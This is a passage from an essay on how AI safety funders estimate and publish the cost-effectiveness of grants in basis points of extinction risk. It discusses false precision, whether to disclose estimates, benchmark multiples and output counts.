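He considers three defences of false certainty. The first is that the public might be unable to cope with uncertainty, but he finds little evidence that this is true of people in general. The second is that a single number makes decisions simpler, though they may be worse if the number is wrong. The third is that a shared number can help people coordinate. He accepts that these benefits might matter in a few settings. Coordination is a weak reason for false certainty in AI safety, because Coefficient Giving's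 *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says the field needs funders who will make different bets and correct its blind spots.

### Whether to publish the number at all

The budget office has to publish something, but a private funder could keep its estimate to itself. The best reason to keep it private is that readers will drop the caveats. In *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy*, an interview study about minimum alcohol prices in the UK, an academic complained that supporters of the policy quoted the number of lives it would save without acknowledging that the figure came from a model. *Global estimates of country health indicators* reports that policymakers and the media "demand a single figure".

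An estimate of extinction risk is especially easy to abuse. If $1 billion reduces the risk by ten basis points, a campaigner could multiply that reduction by eight billion people and claim that the money saves eight million lives at $125 each. That figure would omit the range and the assumed baseline, and it would include futures in which people lose power but nobody dies.

Even an invented figure can mislead readers. Trazzi (2025) asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* whether anyone publishes estimates of how far a donation to a particular organisation would lower extinction risk. He illustrated the format he wanted with a made-up example in which $10 million lowers the risk of AI causing extinction before 2035 by 0.01% to 0.1%. If those percentages are absolute, they equal 100 to 1,000 basis points per $1 billion, well above the published best guesses of 4 to 40.

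The main reply is that funders use numbers to guide grants whether or not anyone publishes them. A staff member at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, told Trazzi that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates. Someone from Manifund suggested that large funders have little reason to publish their analyses, since they can show them privately to their own donors and would face criticism if they published. A donor who chooses AI safety over malaria nets makes an implicit estimate even without writing down a number.

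Publishing a number lets other people correct it. Nobody else could have caught Sempere's conversion error if he had kept the figures private. Funders may find it easier to admit a mistake if they were open about the uncertainty from the start. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study in which people learned that vaccines were less effective than a government representative had said. Their trust fell less if the initial statement had mentioned uncertainty.

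There is also some direct evidence that numbers don't make readers reckless. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) presented national security decisions to 407 professionals and 3,017 other people. Participants who saw probabilities as numbers rather than words were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering information. But when participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if they were poor at the task. People who make estimates may therefore need more protection from false precision than people who read them.

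On balance, a funder should publish any estimate that influences its grants, provided the range appears in the same sentence as the mean. It should wait to publish until its other judges have written down their own estimates, so nobody anchors on the first one. In the replies to Trazzi, Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, pointed out that estimates in this field go out of date quickly, so each one also needs a review date. Neel Nanda suggested estimating effects conditional on a stated worldview. For the $1 billion gift, that could mean one estimate for a world where AI companies adopt outside research and another for a world where they ignore it.

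### Comparisons, multiples and outputs

A funder can avoid estimating risk reduction in basis points by comparing projects with each other. Suppose two research groups each want $1 million to develop a similar safety technique, and one has a 20% chance of getting AI companies to adopt it while the other has a 10% chance. The first is twice as good a use of money, however much adoption would reduce the risk, because that unknown amount cancels out. It doesn't cancel when one project is research and the other is a campaign for a new law, because success in each could reduce the risk by a different amount.

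Coefficient Giving instead uses the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner, as a benchmark. It says it can typically point outside donors to grants that are "2-5x as cost-effective". It explains that some good projects don't suit Good Ventures, and that many policy groups need a wider range of funders. Some organisations also limit how much they take from any one source, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give them about a dollar more. Crediting the donor with all of that second dollar would overstate their effect, because it would probably have gone to another grant.

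Stating a grant's effectiveness as a multiple of a benchmark grant's can help someone who has already decided to fund AI safety, but not someone choosing between AI safety and malaria nets. A grant five times as good as the benchmark lowers the risk by 50 basis points per $1 billion if the benchmark lowers it by 10, but by only 0.1 if the benchmark lowers it by 0.02. At 0.1, the grant is slightly worse than the nets on Laura Duffy's figures. The benchmark also changes over time, because Good Ventures' marginal grant will probably get worse as Good Ventures spends more.

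The remaining option is to report countable outputs. Coefficient Giving says that BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, has trained over 4,500 people, and that MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving also funded Cybench, a test of AI models' hacking skills that evaluators now use before companies release new models. These facts are much easier to check than a change in extinction risk, but some of the alumni would have entered the field anyway. Manski warns about researchers who avoid an uncertain question by giving a precise answer to a less important one, and a funder who reports only outputs may be doing the same.

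Reporting outputs is more informative when the report also states how much effect they would need to have. At $1.5 million per career, the $1 billion gift pays for 667 careers in AI safety. To reach the donor's threshold of 10 basis points, each career would have to avert 1.5 microdooms on average. The funder can publish that figure without endorsing any estimate of what a career achieves, and can later check how many of the 667 people stayed in the field.
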